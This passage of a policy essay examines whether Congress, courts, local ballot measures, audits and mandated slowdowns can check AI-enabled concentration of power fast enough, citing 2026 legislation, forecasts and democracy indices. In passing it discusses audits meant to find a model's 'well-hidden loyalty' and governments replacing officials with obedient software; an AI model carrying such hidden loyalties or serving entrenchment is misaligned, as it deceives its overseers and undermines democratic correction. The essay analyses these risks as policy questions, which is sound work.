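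In the three-year example, audits twice a year would cut the average wait for detection from six months to three, and growth from 64-fold to about 45-fold. But the draft would also stop states from acting for three years, so they could not pass their own laws if Congress were slow to respond to the auditors' findings. Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal plan so far for the safety of advanced AI, but thinks it would do more harm than good unless its sponsors narrow the part that overrides state laws.

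Congress struggled to agree on a response to AI. After AI executives issued a series of warnings in September, members seemed newly willing to act, but most were about to leave Washington until after the November election. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson told AI companies to slow themselves down if they wanted to, while Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries called for immediate legislation. Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

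Democrats won both chambers of Congress and will take control in January 2027. Smith (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight are now possible. Trump can block any bill that lacks two-thirds support in both chambers, so the election may have sped up decisions in Congress without speeding up the whole process of correction.

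### AI progress over the same years

METR reported in March 2025 that the length of software tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that trend held, the tasks would become roughly 2,500 times as long between the proposal of the AI Act and the date its main high-risk rules apply. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best models' efficiency at choosing AI experiments had grown faster, doubling about every three months since December 2025.

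Forecasters have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Professional forecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts were also too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94 per cent by September.

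This matters for laws that act in advance, because legislators who rely on forecasts that are too slow will think they have time to spare. But 18 months is a short record, and forecasters who have just been too cautious may overcorrect.

None of these measures tracks how fast anyone's power is becoming entrenched. A model can get much better at mathematics without making it any harder to vote out a president. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could do every human task by 2047, while several company leaders expect human-level AI within a few years. A law that takes seven years would be early if AI reaches that point in 2047, but far too late if the company leaders are right. Todd's results are a reason to doubt the later date, but rulers could become entrenched well before AI can do every human task, or remain removable even after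 it can.

### Checks that took days or weeks

Courts can move quickly when they don't have to wait for a new law. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued, though her final ruling took another five months. Such an order prevents harm while a case continues, but the party asking for it must meet a demanding standard, and a higher court can lift it. Companies and presidents can also use these orders to block a check, as the pause in Colorado shows.

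Romania's Constitutional Court acted even faster in 2024, when it annulled the first round of a presidential election 12 days after the vote. The decision followed reports of a Russian influence campaign that, as George and Klaus note, used AI and other digital tools. The court may have protected the election, but it also cancelled millions of votes on evidence it had less than two weeks to weigh. Much of the delay in democratic procedures exists to prevent mistakes, so a faster correction carries a greater risk of error, even if it turns out well.

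On November 3, 2026, American voters sided against the data centres that AI needs in nearly every local measure on the ballot. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents objected to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution, and few were voting about the concentration of power.

The votes could still slow the companies down. A data centre takes years to plan, connect and build, so opponents have time to object, whereas a company can update a model overnight. But each vote binds only one place, so a company that Harwood's neighbours turn away can look for another town, and a town has no say over what happens in data centres elsewhere.

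Employees of AI companies raised an alarm before any regulator did. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Within two months, Amodei had called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed the idea. But the employees could not impose anything, and by then members of Congress were leaving to campaign.

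### Slowing AI instead of speeding up the checks

A check can also act in time if the power it is meant to limit grows more slowly. If the agency's programme doubled every year instead of every six months, it would grow 8-fold during a three-year delay instead of 64-fold. Slowing development helps every check, including those that nobody knows how to speed up, such as elections.

Amodei, who opposes a general pause, set out a detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Leading developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices, and the government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

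The wait is meant to slow the feedback loop in AI research. Suppose a company produces a new model every six months, each twice as capable as the last by some measure. Without a wait, six generations in three years would increase capability 64-fold. A 90-day wait that stretched each cycle to nine months would allow four generations and 16-fold growth. With a 60-day wait, growth would be about 23-fold. Both figures are well below the 32-fold growth under continuous auditing in the earlier example. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

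Someone would also have to use the 90 days to carry out an audit. The most basic audit that Brundage and colleagues describe takes a few weeks to a few months, so it might fit, but an audit thorough enough to find a well-hidden loyalty would not. If auditors did find something, the wait would achieve little unless the government was willing to extend it.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", which is regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control, often by burdening their smaller rivals. The worry is reasonable because a company as large as Anthropic can pay for evaluators and lawyers more easily than a start-up can, and a mandatory wait could protect whoever is ahead when it begins. If the rules covered open models, they could also remove one of the things that let others compete for power.

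A rule can benefit Anthropic and still reduce the danger, so the charge doesn't show that the plan is wrong. Rules that apply only to the few most powerful models would spare most small companies, and officials, rather than the companies, could set the thresholds. The voluntary restraint Johnson prefers also seems unlikely to last, since any company that slowed down alone would lose ground to the others.

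A bigger concern is who would hold the power to block training. In June 2026, one order from the Commerce Department took Anthropic's best models offline everywhere. A president with permanent authority over training could delay a critic's company and approve an ally's without scrutiny. Independent officials and quick appeals would reduce that risk, but each appeal would make the correction take longer.

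### Democracy indices and AI

If AI were already helping rulers outrun democratic checks, the effect might appear in indices of democracy. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, asks thousands of experts to rate countries' elections, courts, media and civil liberties. George and Klaus report that, by its measure, the average person had about as much democracy in 2024 as in 1985. Autocracies outnumbered democracies, 91 to 88, for the first time in 20 years. Almost 40 per cent of people lived in countries that were becoming more autocratic, against about 5 per cent in countries becoming more democratic.

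V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026*, which covers 2025, found that its average level of democracy had fallen further, to where it was in 1978, and stopped classing the United States as a liberal democracy. That average is weighted by population, so changes in a few very populous countries can change it a lot. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* reported a 20th consecutive year of decline, with political rights and civil liberties worsening in 54 countries and improving in 35.

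These figures can't isolate AI's effect. The decline began more than 15 years before ChatGPT, and coups, wars and elected leaders who weaken the courts all contributed. AI also spread to most countries at about the same time, so there are few comparable places without it. A simple correlation would also mislead, because governments that are becoming more repressive have more reason to buy surveillance. Beraja and colleagues could get around this problem within China by using the weather, but a single yearly score for each country doesn't allow a similar method.

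George and Klaus cite some scholars who think older problems, such as voters being kept from the polls, threaten democracy more than AI does, and others who think fears about AI in the 2024 elections were overblown. The indices don't prove that AI is harmless, because they rate what experts can see, such as whether courts are independent and elections are fair. A government could replace half its officials with obedient software and keep the same score until it did something visible, such as ignoring a court.
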